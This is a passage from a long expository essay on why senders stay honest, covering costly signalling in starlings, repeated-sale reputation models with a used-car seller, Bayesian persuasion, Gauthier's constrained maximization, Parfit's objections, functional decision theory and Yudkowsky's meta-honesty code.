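The theory predicted people's honesty less well. When switching cost low-quality senders more, the theory allowed a completely honest equilibrium, but towards the end only about 65% of high-quality senders used the strong symbol, while more than 90% of low-quality senders kept to the weak one. Receivers were right 58% of the time, not much better than chance.

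### Begging starlings

Godfray's model assumes that begging costs every chick the same but that hungry chicks gain more from food. Under these assumptions, begging must be costly to be honest. Parejo-Pulido, Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health*, looked for this cost in 58 spotless starling nestlings, a pair from each of 29 nests. For two days, both chicks in a pair got the same amount of food on the same schedule, but one was fed as soon as it gaped and the other had to beg for up to 30 seconds longer each time.

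The second group begged for 97 seconds an hour on average, compared with 27 for the first. Yet the researchers found no significant difference in any of 14 measures, including weight, stress hormones, immune function and chemical damage to cells. Earlier studies had often found that begging weakened the immune response, but many of them had stimulated the begging chicks more, which may itself have caused stress.

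The result counts against a physiological cost, though the experiment lasted only two days and could have missed a small effect. It is also a problem for the trade-off theory. The chicks that begged longer were no hungrier than their siblings, and their average bout was longer than any the researchers had recorded in wild broods of that age. If exaggeration on this scale does the chick no physical harm, something else must discourage it. Exaggerated begging might attract predators or take food from siblings who share the chick's genes, neither of which the experiment tested, or parents might not respond to it.

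Begging may not be very informative about hunger. Redondo and Parejo-Pulido (2026), in *Effectiveness of multi-component, dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger*, scored 934 feedings in 24 wild starling broods. Hungrier chicks stretched higher and begged sooner, but a chick's posture and place in the begging order together removed only 3% to 4% of the uncertainty about how long it had gone without food. In the laboratory, chicks reached the most upright posture in 19% of displays after 30 minutes without food and in 48% after 90 minutes. Posture distinguished very hungry chicks from well-fed ones but gave little information about those in between.

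Redondo and Parejo-Pulido think this fits a partial pooling equilibrium, in which chicks in several conditions beg in the same way. The biased financial adviser similarly reported only a range of figures. If Redondo and Parejo-Pulido are right, biologists spent decades looking for the cost that sustained a precise signal of hunger, although begging signals hunger only imprecisely.

### The Sir Philip Sidney game

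Maynard Smith illustrated honest signalling with a simple game, the Sir Philip Sidney game, named after the Elizabethan poet who is said to have given his water to another wounded soldier. One animal may or may not be thirsty. It can signal that it is, but signalling lowers its chance of survival. Another animal has water and can give it away at some risk to its own survival. The two are related, so each also values the other's survival, weighted by their degree of relatedness, *r*.

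Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025), in *Maynard Smith revisited*, had pairs of computer programs learn the game by trial and error over 1,000 runs of 500 rounds each. With their best learning settings, the potential recipient most often learned never to signal, in 83%, 46% and 82% of runs for three sets of payoffs. The donor mostly learned to keep the water in the first case and give it away in the other two. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi conclude that the game provides no incentive for honest signalling.

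Their simulations don't support so general a conclusion. The recipient was either always thirsty or never thirsty, so a signal could not have told the donor anything new. Even if its thirst had varied, a signal would have been pointless, because the donor's best choice didn't depend on it in any of the three cases. A donor survives with probability *U* if it gives the water away, and with certainty if it doesn't. A recipient without water dies if it is thirsty and survives with probability *V* if it isn't. Giving to a thirsty relative is therefore worthwhile if *r* is greater than 1 − *U*, and giving to one that isn't thirsty is worthwhile if *r*(1 − *V*) is greater than 1 − *U*. In the first case (*r* = 0.5, *U* = 0.2, *V* = 0.2) neither condition holds, and in the other two both do.

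With *r* = 0.5, *U* = 0.7 and *V* = 0.8, honesty does depend on the signal's cost. The donor wants to help only a thirsty relative, but a relative that isn't thirsty would gain 0.05 from the water, after allowing for its concern for the donor. If signalling costs a relative 0.1, thirsty or not, only a thirsty one gains by signalling for water, so there is an honest equilibrium. If it costs less than 0.05, there is no honest equilibrium in which the donor gives water in response to the signal.

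### What defenders can say

In that last example an honest signal does have to be costly. The signal costs the same whether or not the animal is thirsty, so any cost high enough to deter a cheat also falls on an honest signaller. Defenders of costly signalling can reasonably say that nature often works this way. A loud call may attract a hawk however hungry the chick is, and Lachmann and colleagues accept that begging will be costly if its main cost is of this kind.

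They also expect costs to persist when receivers can't check a signal. A peahen learns how healthy her chicks are only long after mating, when it is too late to punish their father. Any penalty for a misleadingly long train must therefore come from growing and carrying it, and such costs rarely stay near zero up to the honest length and then rise sharply. However, Számadó and colleagues cite studies in which the train did not hinder movement and males with longer trains took off faster. But if the fittest males grow the longest trains, comparing different males can't show what a train costs the bird that carries it.

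An experiment with blue jays, which Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi cite, found that honesty persisted when signals were costly and disappeared when they cost little. This result is compatible with either theory, because raising the cost of a signal usually raises the cost of a false one too.

In 2014, Grafen, Jay Biernaskie and Jennifer Perry argued that costly signalling theory still gives the evolutionary reason for honesty. Some signals are honest because an animal physically can't fake them, as when only a large toad can produce a deep croak. They regarded such constraints as one mechanism that produces honesty, not as a rival explanation. Számadó and colleagues agree that physical constraints can keep signals honest, but deny that this supports a theory that requires honest signals to be costly.

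Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Economists call Spence's model a costly-signalling model because it includes a cost. Everyone agrees that honest signalling requires that cheating not benefit the cheater, but this nearly restates the definition of an honest equilibrium and leaves open where the cost of cheating comes from. Among house sparrows, a black bib signals fighting ability but costs almost nothing to grow. According to Lachmann and colleagues, the bib stays reliable because other sparrows can test its owner in a fight, and they attack birds whose bibs exaggerate their strength.

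## Repeated dealings: when reputation makes honesty pay

Sparrows punish cheating by attacking a bird with a misleading bib. Car buyers can punish a dishonest seller who wants to stay in business by taking their business elsewhere. This is presumably what people mean when they say that honesty is the best policy. It was bad advice for the owner of a bad car who had only one car to sell, because that owner had no later sales to lose.

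Suppose instead that a seller offers one car a month, each time to a new buyer who cares only about his own purchase. Each car is good with probability *q*, independently of the others. Every buyer knows what the seller said about each earlier car and how it turned out. As before, she gets 1 from a sale, and the buyer gains 1 from a good car and loses 1 on a bad one. She values a payoff next month at δ times the same payoff now. The discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1 and can reflect impatience or the chance that she will be out of business by then.

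### Four good cars in ten

Let *q* be 0.4. A buyer who ignores the seller would lose 0.2 on average by buying, so he leaves. Suppose buyers believe her until she calls a bad car good, and after that nobody believes her or buys from her again. An honest seller makes a sale whenever her car is good, so she earns 0.4 a month on average. If she lies about a bad car, she gains 1 now but loses all her later sales, which are worth 0.4(δ + δ² + δ³ + …), or 0.4δ/(1 − δ). Honesty is therefore her best policy if 0.4δ/(1 − δ) is at least 1, that is, if δ is at least 1/1.4, or about 0.71.

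If δ is 0.9, her later sales are worth 3.6 and she does better to tell the truth. If it is 0.5, they are worth only 0.4 and she does better to lie. A seller who cares equally about all months, but might go out of business before the next one, does better to tell the truth if the chance of that is 25% each month, and to lie if it is 30%.

Best and Quigley (2016), in *Persuasion for the Long-Run*, do the same calculation for a construction firm that needs each new mayor to approve a project. They also prove that when listeners later learn the facts, a sufficiently patient speaker can be truthful in equilibrium if and only if she earns more by telling the truth than in her worst equilibrium of the one-shot game. With four good cars in ten, she earns 0.4 by telling the truth and nothing in the worst equilibrium, so the condition holds.

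### Six good cars in ten

When *q* is 0.6, buyers who don't trust the seller buy anyway. An honest seller averages 0.6 sales a month, while a seller nobody believes makes one. Losing the buyers' trust wouldn't reduce her sales, so she has no reason to protect it, however patient she is.

Buyers can't solve this with a cleverer punishment. As in the one-shot sale, at least one of the seller's usual messages must leave a buyer confident enough to buy, and she can send that message every month and sell every car. Buyers as a group might like to threaten a boycott, but each would give up an expected gain of 0.2 by joining it, and he will never deal with her again to make it back.

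When *q* is below one half, honesty requires a δ of at least 1/(1 + *q*). That minimum falls from 0.91 when 10% of the cars are good to 0.67 when 49% are. When 51% are good, no δ is high enough. So reputation can keep a seller honest when most of her cars are bad, but not when most are good.

### Detection, endings and forgiveness

In the calculation for four good cars in ten, buyers always found out about a lie. In *Persuasion for the Long Run*, Best and Quigley (2017) consider an online seller whose customers' reviews are correct only with probability *p*. After a bad review, buyers stop believing her for a while. Only a share *p* of her lies leads to bad reviews, so each bad review must cost her 1/*p* in lost sales to cancel the gain of 1 from each lie. But a share 1 − *p* of her honest sales also gets bad reviews, and buyers must punish her for these too. The table applies this reasoning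 to the car sale with *q* at 0.4.

| Share of reviews that are correct | Honest seller's average earnings | Lowest δ at which she can be honest |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| 90% | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| 80% | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| 60% | 0.13 | 0.93 |

Oddly, the buyers who punish her know that she told the truth, since in this equilibrium she always does. They stay away because everyone expects her claims to be worthless for a while after a bad review. If they ignored bad reviews, she would have no reason to be honest. Reputation gives her no reason to be honest about things buyers never discover, such as how many other people have looked at the car.

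A known ending does more harm than bad reviews. Suppose everyone knows that the seller will retire after her twelfth car. When she sells that car, she has no later sales to protect, so she will call it good whatever its condition, and the twelfth buyer won't believe her. She therefore has no trust to lose when she sells the eleventh car, and the eleventh buyer won't believe her either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier buyer, so she never sells anything. An uncertain ending doesn't cause this problem if the chance of another month is always high enough.

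Buyers also have to agree on how to respond to a lie. A seller who has lied could promise to be honest from now on. If she kept the promise and buyers believed it, she and they would each gain 0.4 a month on average, whereas both get nothing if buyers stay away. But if everyone expects buyers to trust her again after a lie, she loses nothing by lying, and even her first buyer has no reason to believe her. A buyer has reason to stay away only if he expects the others to do the same, because a seller who could win them back might have a reason to be honest with him.

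### The folk theorem

Even when all these conditions hold, honesty is only one possible equilibrium. In another, called babbling, the seller calls every car good and buyers never believe her.

The general result behind this is the folk theorem, so called because game theorists all knew it in the 1950s although nobody had published it. Roughly, if the players in a repeated game are patient enough, almost any combination of average payoffs can arise in some equilibrium, provided the combination is possible and gives each player more than the others could hold him down to. The standard version applies to players who keep meeting each other.

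Suppose the seller has one regular customer, who comes every week, and that four cars in ten are good. They could settle into a routine in which she is honest in odd weeks and calls every car good in even weeks, and he buys whatever she calls good. If either breaks the routine, he never buys again. She earns 0.4 on average in odd weeks and 1 in even weeks, or 0.7 overall. He gains 0.4 on average in odd weeks and loses 0.2 in even weeks, or gains 0.1 overall. He puts up with the even weeks because he would get nothing if he stopped buying.

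This is an equilibrium as long as both have a δ of at least 0.56. Complete honesty needs a δ of at least 0.71, so a seller with a δ of 0.6 could keep to the routine but not be honest every week. The routine gives her more to lose, which makes her more reliable in the odd weeks. The folk theorem therefore supports honesty just as it supports a fixed timetable of lies, and it gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

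### Saving up trust for one large lie

So far buyers have known what the seller wants. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) considers the case where they are unsure of her motives and can learn about them only from what she does. She then benefits from building a reputation for reliability, and at some point she may benefit from using that reputation to deceive them.

Suppose a seller will sell nine ordinary cars, each worth 1 to her, and then a vintage car worth 20, after which she will retire. Buyers think she is equally likely to be someone who never lies or a swindler who cares only about money. Four cars in ten are good, and the buyer of the vintage car would gain as much from a good one as he would lose on a bad one.

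The swindler tells the truth about all nine ordinary cars. A lie about one of them would gain her 1, but it would reveal that she is a swindler and lose her the sale of the vintage car. She then calls the vintage car good whether or not it is. The buyer knows that she may be a swindler, but her claim is still true with probability 0.4/(0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1), or 57%, so he buys despite the 43% chance that she is lying.

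The seller's nine true statements have told the tenth buyer nothing about her character, because a swindler would have made them too. He buys only because he was fairly trusting to begin with. If buyers had started out believing there was less than a one in three chance that she was honest, her record would have had to convince them, and it could do that only if some swindlers exposed themselves by lying to earlier buyers. But because buyers were unsure whether she was a swindler, nine of them get honest advice. Had they been certain she was one, knowing when the sales would end would have ruined trade from the start.

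*Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) studies relationships in which the parties choose the stakes. In car sales, for example, starting with cheap cars limits what a swindler can take early, but it does not protect whoever later buys an expensive one. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) describe a similar pattern in espionage. A spy with a secret source waits before using the information, so that the target thinks its secrets are safe and acts on them more openly.

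### A reputation for lying in moderation

A seller who could choose any reputation might not choose complete honesty. Suppose that 40 of her 100 cars are good, and buyers know that she calls all the good cars and two thirds of the bad ones "good". She then calls 80 cars good, and half of them are. A one-half chance of getting a good car is just enough for buyers to buy, so she sells all 80, twice as many as an honest seller would, and her buyers gain nothing on average.

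Economists call this Bayesian persuasion, after Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2009), in which the sender commits to a policy before learning the facts. Without such a commitment, the seller will want to lie about every bad car, but one might hope that repeated dealings could hold her to two thirds of them.

Lying can't earn the seller more than 0.4 a month on average if buyers see her whole record and know her motives. Best and Quigley give a simple argument for this. To lie about some bad cars and admit to others, she must be indifferent between lying and admitting. A lie earns her 1 now, so it must cost her exactly 1 in later sales. If she happened to admit the truth about every bad car, she would sell only good cars and earn at most 0.4 a month. Because she was indifferent each time, lying would have earned her the same, so no pattern of lies can earn her more. Pei (2023),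 in *Repeated communication with private lying costs*, proves that the limit holds however patient she is, and also if she has a known dislike of lying that is too weak to stop her.

In equilibrium, a patient seller can still pass off two thirds of her bad cars as good, but she must lose about two and a half months of trade for each lie. She lies in four months out of ten when buyers trust her, so she spends half of her time without customers. This reduces her average monthly payoff from 0.8 to 0.4, the same as she could have earned by being honest. Her buyers get nothing, whereas honesty would have given them 0.4 a month.

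Best and Quigley propose a remedy that needs only a coin and a cup, though a die works better for the car sale. Each month the seller rolls the die under a cup and looks at it, but the buyer sees it only after deciding whether to buy. If the car is bad, she calls it good when the die shows 1 to 4 and admits the truth when it shows 5 or 6. The buyer faces the same odds as before. But once he lifts the cup, everyone can check whether she followed her rule, so buyers need to punish her only if she lies on a 5 or a 6. She sells 80% of her cars and never loses buyers' trust, even though her rule requires her to lie about some of the bad ones.

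In an early draft of *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (2020), Pei objects that the sender would have to disclose the coin truthfully, which is against her interest. A cup that the buyer lifts himself avoids this problem, and Best and Quigley note that cryptographers already have a digital equivalent. Still, the objection shows how easily a scheme for making one statement credible can come to depend on another statement being true.

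A website that hides part of the seller's record can also help. In Best and Quigley's 2017 draft, the site publishes only a good or bad rating. A good rating lasts for many months, and then the site tests whether the seller's claims and her reviews fit the agreed pattern. If she fails, she gets a bad rating for a fixed time and nobody buys. Buyers don't know when the next test is due, so they go by her average honesty. Mistaken reviews largely cancel out over a long period, so a seller who keeps to the pattern almost always passes. The published version, *Persuasion for the long run*, concludes that such a coarse summary can support, without costly punishment, any communication equilibrium that the seller prefers to one-shot cheap talk. These equilibria include complete honesty, even when reviews are unreliable, and lying about two bad cars in three.

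Best and Quigley cite a 2002 rule that made American brokerages publish the distribution of their recommendations. "Buy" recommendations fell from 60% to 42% of the total, and stock prices began to respond more strongly to them. This suggests that clients believed the advice more once they knew how often a firm said "buy", though it doesn't show that the firms became fully honest.

### When buyers think she may have a fixed habit

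The limit of 0.4 assumed that buyers know the seller's motives. Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022), in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, suppose that buyers also give some probability to her being a seller who always lies at a certain rate out of habit. If the habit is to call 60% of bad cars good, a seller who has it sells 76% of her cars. Using a theorem by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine, Mathevet and colleagues show that a sufficiently patient seller without the habit earns at least about as much as one with it in every equilibrium, because she could imitate it.

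Her honesty depends on her reputation, however, so she does not simply imitate the habit. When her reputation is moderate, she sometimes admits that a car is bad, which makes buyers more confident that she has the habit, and sometimes lies, which makes them less confident. The better reputation is her reward for admitting the truth, so buyers don't have to punish every lie with months of lost trade. When her reputation is very high, she lies about every bad car and buyers still believe her. With a 60% habit, it is worth buyers' while to believe her as long as they are at least 83% sure that she has it. Mathevet and colleagues mention Toyota's safety recalls and Volkswagen's emissions scandal as anecdotal signs that firms relax their standards when they are most popular.

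Mathevet and colleagues found that she can do badly by imitating a habit too close to the ideal rate of two thirds. For any given level of patience, if the habit is close enough to that rate, she can earn no more than she would with no reputation to build, unless buyers are already almost certain that she has that habit.

### When buyers don't know how much she minds lying

A seller who lies at a fixed rate regardless of her interests would be strange, and Pei's model has no such seller. All its sellers are rational, but they dislike lying to different degrees, and each seller alone knows how much she dislikes it. In the main version, a seller's disutility from lying is always less than 1, the value of a sale, so everyone knows she would lie about a bad car if buyers believed her.

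Suppose the seller has a lying cost of *c*, and the highest cost that buyers consider possible is *C*. Pei proves that as she becomes very patient, the most she can earn in equilibrium approaches

*q*[1 + (*C* − *c*)/(2*q* + *C*(1 − 2*q*))].

The table gives the result for a seller who doesn't mind lying at all (*c* = 0), when *q* is 0.4.

| Highest lying cost buyers think possible | The most she can earn on average |
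|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.77 |
| Just under 1 | 0.80 |

The seller profits because buyers think she might have a conscience. The formula doesn't depend on how likely they think this is. If they think it unlikely, she needs longer to build her reputation, but a very patient seller hardly minds the delay. The most scrupulous seller has nobody more trustworthy to imitate, so she can't earn more than 0.4.

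In the equilibrium that Pei constructs, buyers at first trust every claim, and all sellers lie about some bad cars and admit to others. Scrupulous sellers admit more often, so each admission improves a seller's reputation and each lie damages it. A seller can rebuild her reputation after lying, which lets her keep profiting from lies for a long time. This initial phase ends when her reputation is nearly perfect or when she has lied too often. Pei also shows that in equilibria where sellers earn close to the maximum, no seller keeps mixing lies and truth in every period. The result shows how much sellers can earn but doesn't guarantee that they will earn it. Pei describes it as "a proof of concept rather than a general lesson", since it covers only a special class of games.

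He then adds ethical sellers, whose lying cost is above 1 and who would tell the truth even to a buyer who believed everything. If sellers can also send messages that carry no lying cost, then in one equilibrium each seller reveals at the start whether she is ethical. Those who say they are ethical tell the truth from then on and earn 0.4. The others admit that they are not, and may gain by doing so, because they can then earn up to the amounts in the table.

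Without these extra messages, very ethical sellers can limit how often swindlers lie. If some sellers would never lie, moderately ethical ones can earn 0.4 by behaving just like them, so they won't accept an equilibrium that requires them to lie often. A swindler who lied as often as she would like would then stand out from both groups.

### A reputation for keeping one's word

Sellers also make promises about what they will do. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) reports that in the early 1990s the bank First Boston failed to pay promised bonuses, and many key staff left for its rival Merrill Lynch. Fudenberg and colleagues ask when a reputation for keeping promises is sure to be worth having.

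In their example, a firm announces each period whether it will supply high or low quality, and a new customer then decides whether to trust it. Customers can see whether the firm has kept its word in the past, and they think it may be a firm that always does. Suppose that in 70% of periods high quality is cheap to supply, and the firm earns 1 by supplying it to a trusting customer. In the other 30% it is so expensive that the firm would lose 1. A firm with a reputation for always supplying high quality may have to supply it even in the expensive periods, and it then averages 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4. A firm that customers trust to keep its word can promise high quality in the cheap periods and low quality in the expensive ones, and average 0.7.

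Yet there is an equilibrium in which even a firm that always keeps its word earns nothing. Customers believe that only a dishonest firm would promise high quality, so the honest firm promises low quality. Nobody buys from it, and it never gets the chance to show that it keeps its promises.

This equilibrium disappears if the firm occasionally can't choose its quality. Suppose it can supply only low quality in 1% of periods, perhaps because the contractor is ill, and only high quality in another 1%, perhaps because an inspector is visiting. An honest firm must then sometimes promise high quality, so customers can't treat the promise as proof of dishonesty. Each time they doubt the promise and the firm keeps it, they become more confident that the firm is honest, so they will believe the promise after a limited number of such periods. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that a patient firm then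 earns at least about 0.67 in every equilibrium. An opportunist can earn this much by always keeping its word, but only because customers already think some firms are incapable of breaking theirs.

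## Agents whose dispositions can be seen

If a customer could see directly whether a firm was capable of breaking its word, she would not need to study its record, and even a firm that would deal with her only once would have a reason to be trustworthy. Some philosophers have tried to derive honesty from this idea by asking which dispositions it is rational to have, as well as which acts it is rational to do.

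### The Foole and the hitchhiker

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes answers a character he calls the Foole, who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever doing so benefits him. The Foole willingly makes agreements but sees no reason to do his part once the other side has done theirs. Hobbes replies that people who know how the Foole thinks will not let him into their agreements, so he can gain only from their mistakes.

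Derek Parfit gave the problem its best-known modern form in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man's car breaks down in the desert at night, and a stranger stops. He has no money with him, but promises her a large reward if she drives him home. Once he is home, he will gain nothing by paying her. But he can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. If he isn't going to pay, she will know and drive on.

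Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later assigned numbers to the story. The reward is $1,000, being left in the desert is as bad as losing $1 million, and the driver judges promises correctly 99% of the time. A traveller who will pay has a 99% chance of a ride worth $999,000 to him after the payment, or about $989,000 on average. One who won't pay gets a ride only if she misjudges him, so his chance of a ride is worth $10,000 on average. The traveller who will pay does better as long as she judges correctly more than about 50.03% of the time.

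A promise the traveller doesn't mean to keep is a lie about his intentions, so her skill gives him a reason not to make one. But to get home, he also has to be someone who will pay.

### Gauthier's condition

David Gauthier built a theory of morality on this idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He distinguished straightforward maximizers, who always choose the act that serves them best, from constrained maximizers, who keep mutually beneficial agreements with people they expect to do the same. In *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (1993), Mintoff notes that constrained maximizers don't let others take advantage of them. When they expect the other person to cheat, they act like straightforward maximizers.

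Suppose two people have made an agreement, and each must now keep it or cheat without knowing what the other will do. The table gives one person's payoffs, and the other's are calculated the same way.

| | Other person keeps the agreement | Other person cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the agreement | 2/3 | 0 |
| Cheat | 1 | 1/3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if they keep the agreement than if they both cheat. Two straightforward maximizers will cheat and get 1/3 each.

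If everyone's disposition were visible, constrained maximizers would keep their agreements with each other and each get a payoff of 2/3, while straightforward maximizers would find nobody to exploit. Gauthier assumed only that people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly. The central claim, as Koons (1994) explains, is that a translucent person is more likely to be taken for a constrained maximizer if she is one.

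Let *r* be the share of constrained maximizers in the population, and let *p* be the chance that two of them recognize each other and cooperate. When a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward one, let *q* be the chance that she mistakes him for a constrained maximizer while he recognizes her as one and exploits her. In all other cases there is no deal, and each gets 1/3.

A constrained maximizer gains an extra 1/3 when she cooperates, which happens with probability *rp*. She loses 1/3 when she is exploited, which happens with probability (1 − *r*)*q*. Her average payoff is therefore 1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3. A straightforward maximizer gains an extra 2/3 when he exploits someone, which happens with probability *rq*, so he averages 1/3 + 2*rq*/3. She does better than he does if *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* is greater than 2*rq*, which simplifies to

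*p*/*q* > (1 + *r*)/*r*.

| Share of constrained maximizers (*r*) | *p*/*q* must exceed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 1% | 101 |

Suppose half the population is constrained and *p* is 0.8. If *q* is 0.2, the ratio of *p* to *q* is 4, and constrained maximizers average 0.43 to straightforward maximizers' 0.40. If *q* rises to 0.3, the ratio falls below 3, and straightforward maximizers do better, averaging 0.43 to 0.42. Even if almost everyone is constrained, the ratio must be above 2 for constrained maximizers to do better, because almost everyone a cheat meets is then a potential victim.

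Franssen (1994, *Constrained maximization reconsidered*) argues that this reasoning applies only to one actor joining a population of people who simply follow rules. If everyone is choosing a disposition, *r* depends on what they choose. When *p*/*q* is 4, for example, constraint is the better choice only if more than a third of the population is constrained. A population in which everyone is constrained is then stable, but so is one in which nobody is, and the formula doesn't determine which will come about.

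### Waiting for each other

Two constrained maximizers who can see each other's dispositions perfectly might still fail to cooperate. Each will keep the agreement if she expects the other to, but as Mintoff points out, it doesn't follow that either will expect it, so both may end up waiting. Defining constrained maximizers instead as people who cooperate with other constrained maximizers would be circular. Mintoff discusses Richmond Campbell's proposal to avoid this circularity by looking for a separate trait, such as being ready to return a favour when the other person has gone first.

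The same difficulty arises for computer programs that can read each other's code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that two such programs may run forever without either determining what the other will do. Peter Danielson wrote an approximate constrained maximizer that cooperates with copies of itself. But he also wrote a program he called a reciprocal cooperator, which did as well against those copies and did better against unconditional cooperators by exploiting them. With the payoffs above, it would get 1 against an unconditional cooperator, while a constrained maximizer would get 2/3.

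The equivalent in conversation is a person who tells the truth to people who can read her and lies to those who would believe anyone. Gauthier's argument compares only two dispositions, so it doesn't show that complete trustworthiness is better than this one.

Sugden defends Gauthier against a different charge, that cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma contradicts game theory by definition. He argues that if the payoffs record only what each player would choose when deciding alone between the outcomes, they don't determine how to play against someone else. Sugden sees constrained maximization as a version of team reasoning, in which players ask what they should do together.

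### Parfit's reply

So far the argument shows at most that being trustworthy can benefit an agent. Gauthier went further, as Darwall (2022) describes. He concluded that the theory of constrained maximization is correct because agents do better if they accept it, and that keeping the agreement is therefore the rational act even when cheating would benefit the agent.

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit denies that this follows. He imagines two people on a desert island who can't hide their dispositions from each other. One has a bomb and tries to enslave the other with threats. The other sensibly protects himself by becoming someone who ignores all threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier's original principle implies that it is rational for the other to refuse and die, because his disposition was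 worth acquiring.

Gauthier at first accepted this, but later said that it is rational to act on a disposition only if one still has reason to think that acquiring it made one's life go better. Parfit then changed the story so that ignoring a threat saved the man's life some time ago, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. The disposition has done him more good than harm, so by the revised principle he should still refuse to hand over the coconut.

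Gauthier could avoid this conclusion by requiring that the disposition be useful at the moment of acting, but then he would lose his argument for keeping promises. Trustworthiness is useful while people are deciding whether to make an agreement with us. It may be a burden once they have done their part, if we could break our promise quickly and in secret. The hitchhiker is in this position when he reaches his front door.

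Parfit also denies that a theory is true because it is in our interest to believe it, citing an objection by Shelly Kagan. Gauthier had originally argued that, under the ordinary theory of self-interest, we should adopt his theory in its place. If the ordinary theory is true, Gauthier's is false, because the two conflict. If the ordinary theory is false, the fact that it supports adopting Gauthier's is no evidence for anything. Gauthier himself imagined a demon who rewards people for false beliefs about rationality, and agreed that the rewards would not make the beliefs true.

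Parfit and Gauthier would still both advise the traveller in the desert to become someone who will pay if he can. They disagree only about whether he acts rationally when he pays. Their disagreement matters in practice if people find it hard to become disposed to do something they consider irrational. Gauthier thought that a government could not sincerely intend to retaliate against a nuclear attack if it believed retaliation would be irrational. Parfit replied that such dispositions are possible, though acquiring them might take drugs or hypnosis.

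He illustrates this with a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, who saw him take it, realizes that threats are now useless. While drugged, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Burning them does nothing to deter the robber, but by Gauthier's principle it is rational because it results from a disposition that was rational to acquire.

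### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in 2017, implies that the traveller should pay and that he needs no drug to do so. An agent following the theory asks which output of its decision procedure would have the best results, counting every place where that output matters. The output of the traveller's procedure determines whether he pays at his front door, and it is also what the driver predicted in the desert. If the output is "pay", he almost certainly gets a ride and loses $1,000, whereas if it is "don't pay", he is almost certainly still in the desert.

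Parfit could answer that the man is already home, and nothing he does now will put him back in the desert. Defenders of functional decision theory accept that paying doesn't cause the earlier rescue. They disagree with Parfit about whether an act should be judged only by what it causes. Comparing the payoffs won't settle this, since both sides agree that people who pay do better in such cases, and that a man who has just reached home would be $1,000 richer if he kept the money.

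Unlike Gauthier's principle, the theory doesn't make every product of a useful disposition rational. The robber reacted to the drug, not to any reasoning about manuscripts, so the theory gives no reason to burn them. The coconut case is harder. If the threat was a genuine lapse that would have happened whatever the islander was going to do, he seems to lose nothing by giving in. But if the bomber can see that the islander gives in to such threats, the bomber has a reason to become prone to lapses.

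Soares warned in 2022 against expecting such theories to make agents generally kind, even though paying the driver may seem decent. The theory changes how an agent pursues its goals, but not the goals themselves. The traveller pays because the driver would otherwise have left him behind. If she rescued everyone regardless, or couldn't tell who would pay, the theory would give him no reason to pay her unless he cared about her or about keeping his word.

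### From promises to statements of fact

The traveller can make his promise true by paying, but if the car seller says a bad car is good, nothing she resolves to do will make that true. If buyers could see her disposition, they would know how she decides what to say and could work out how far to trust her.

If the seller can choose her disposition and cares only about sales, she will choose a dishonest one. When four in ten cars are good, she will choose to lie about two thirds of the bad ones and let buyers see that this is her policy. The same policy sold twice as many cars as honesty when she rolled a die under a cup.

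The financial adviser stood to gain by committing herself to reporting the exact figure. Cheap talk gave her no way to do that, but a visible disposition would. If she were a functional decision theorist and her clients could follow her reasoning, she would therefore tell them everything. A functional decision theorist who sold cars, and whose buyers could follow her reasoning, would lie about two out of every three bad cars.

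The cases differ because the speakers want different things. The adviser wants her client to invest more when he should, so she benefits when he is better informed. The car seller wants buyers to be just confident enough to buy, and some false statements help keep them that way.

The effect of having visible dispositions also depends on who can see them. A criminal gang that can see people's dispositions will recruit those who would lie to the police for it, so visibility could give a potential recruit a reason to become a more reliable liar.

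### Being honest about when one would lie

People can't see each other's dispositions clearly, but they can describe their own. Under Yudkowsky's code in *Meta-Honesty*, a person should be at least as honest as an unusually honest person. She should also answer frankly and accurately when someone invokes the code and asks in what circumstances she would lie.

He was looking for a firmer rule than never saying anything false because, like most people, he would lie to the Gestapo about Jews hidden in his attic. Refusing to answer won't always protect a secret, because someone who refuses only when she has something to hide gives herself away. To avoid this, she would also have to refuse when she has nothing to hide, but there are too many things she might want to hide for her to do this consistently.

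Suppose Ann spends 90% of her evenings at home, 9% at the cinema and 1% hiding a fugitive. Her friend Ben knows from an earlier conversation that she would lie about the fugitive but not about the cinema. When she tells him that she spent last night at home, he can rule out the cinema. The chance that she was hiding a fugitive rises from 1% to 1 in 91, or 1.1%, so her statement hasn't falsely reassured him about that. Yudkowsky admits that she still deceives Ben when there is a fugitive, since he won't always have the possibility in mind. Yudkowsky therefore asks people to tell only lies they could defend to someone who had never heard of the code.

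Questions about honesty can expose secrets. If a Gestapo officer asks a man whether he would lie about hiding Jews, the answer may show whether his attic is worth searching. Yudkowsky proposes that everyone should decline such questions, including people who are hiding no one. Under the code, anyone who does answer must answer truthfully.

The two parts of the code need different justifications. A car seller who openly said that she called two thirds of her bad cars good would satisfy the second part, and she would make more money than an honest seller if buyers believed her. She would not satisfy the first part, and her interests do not require her to.

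Buyers also have no clear reason to believe her description of her own honesty, since a swindler can describe herself as honest too. Yudkowsky relies on people's wish to build trust, and on severe social sanctions for anyone who lies under the code. He also worries that the idea might be too subtle to work, and that people would take it as permission to lie as long as they admitted that they might.

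### True sentences that mislead

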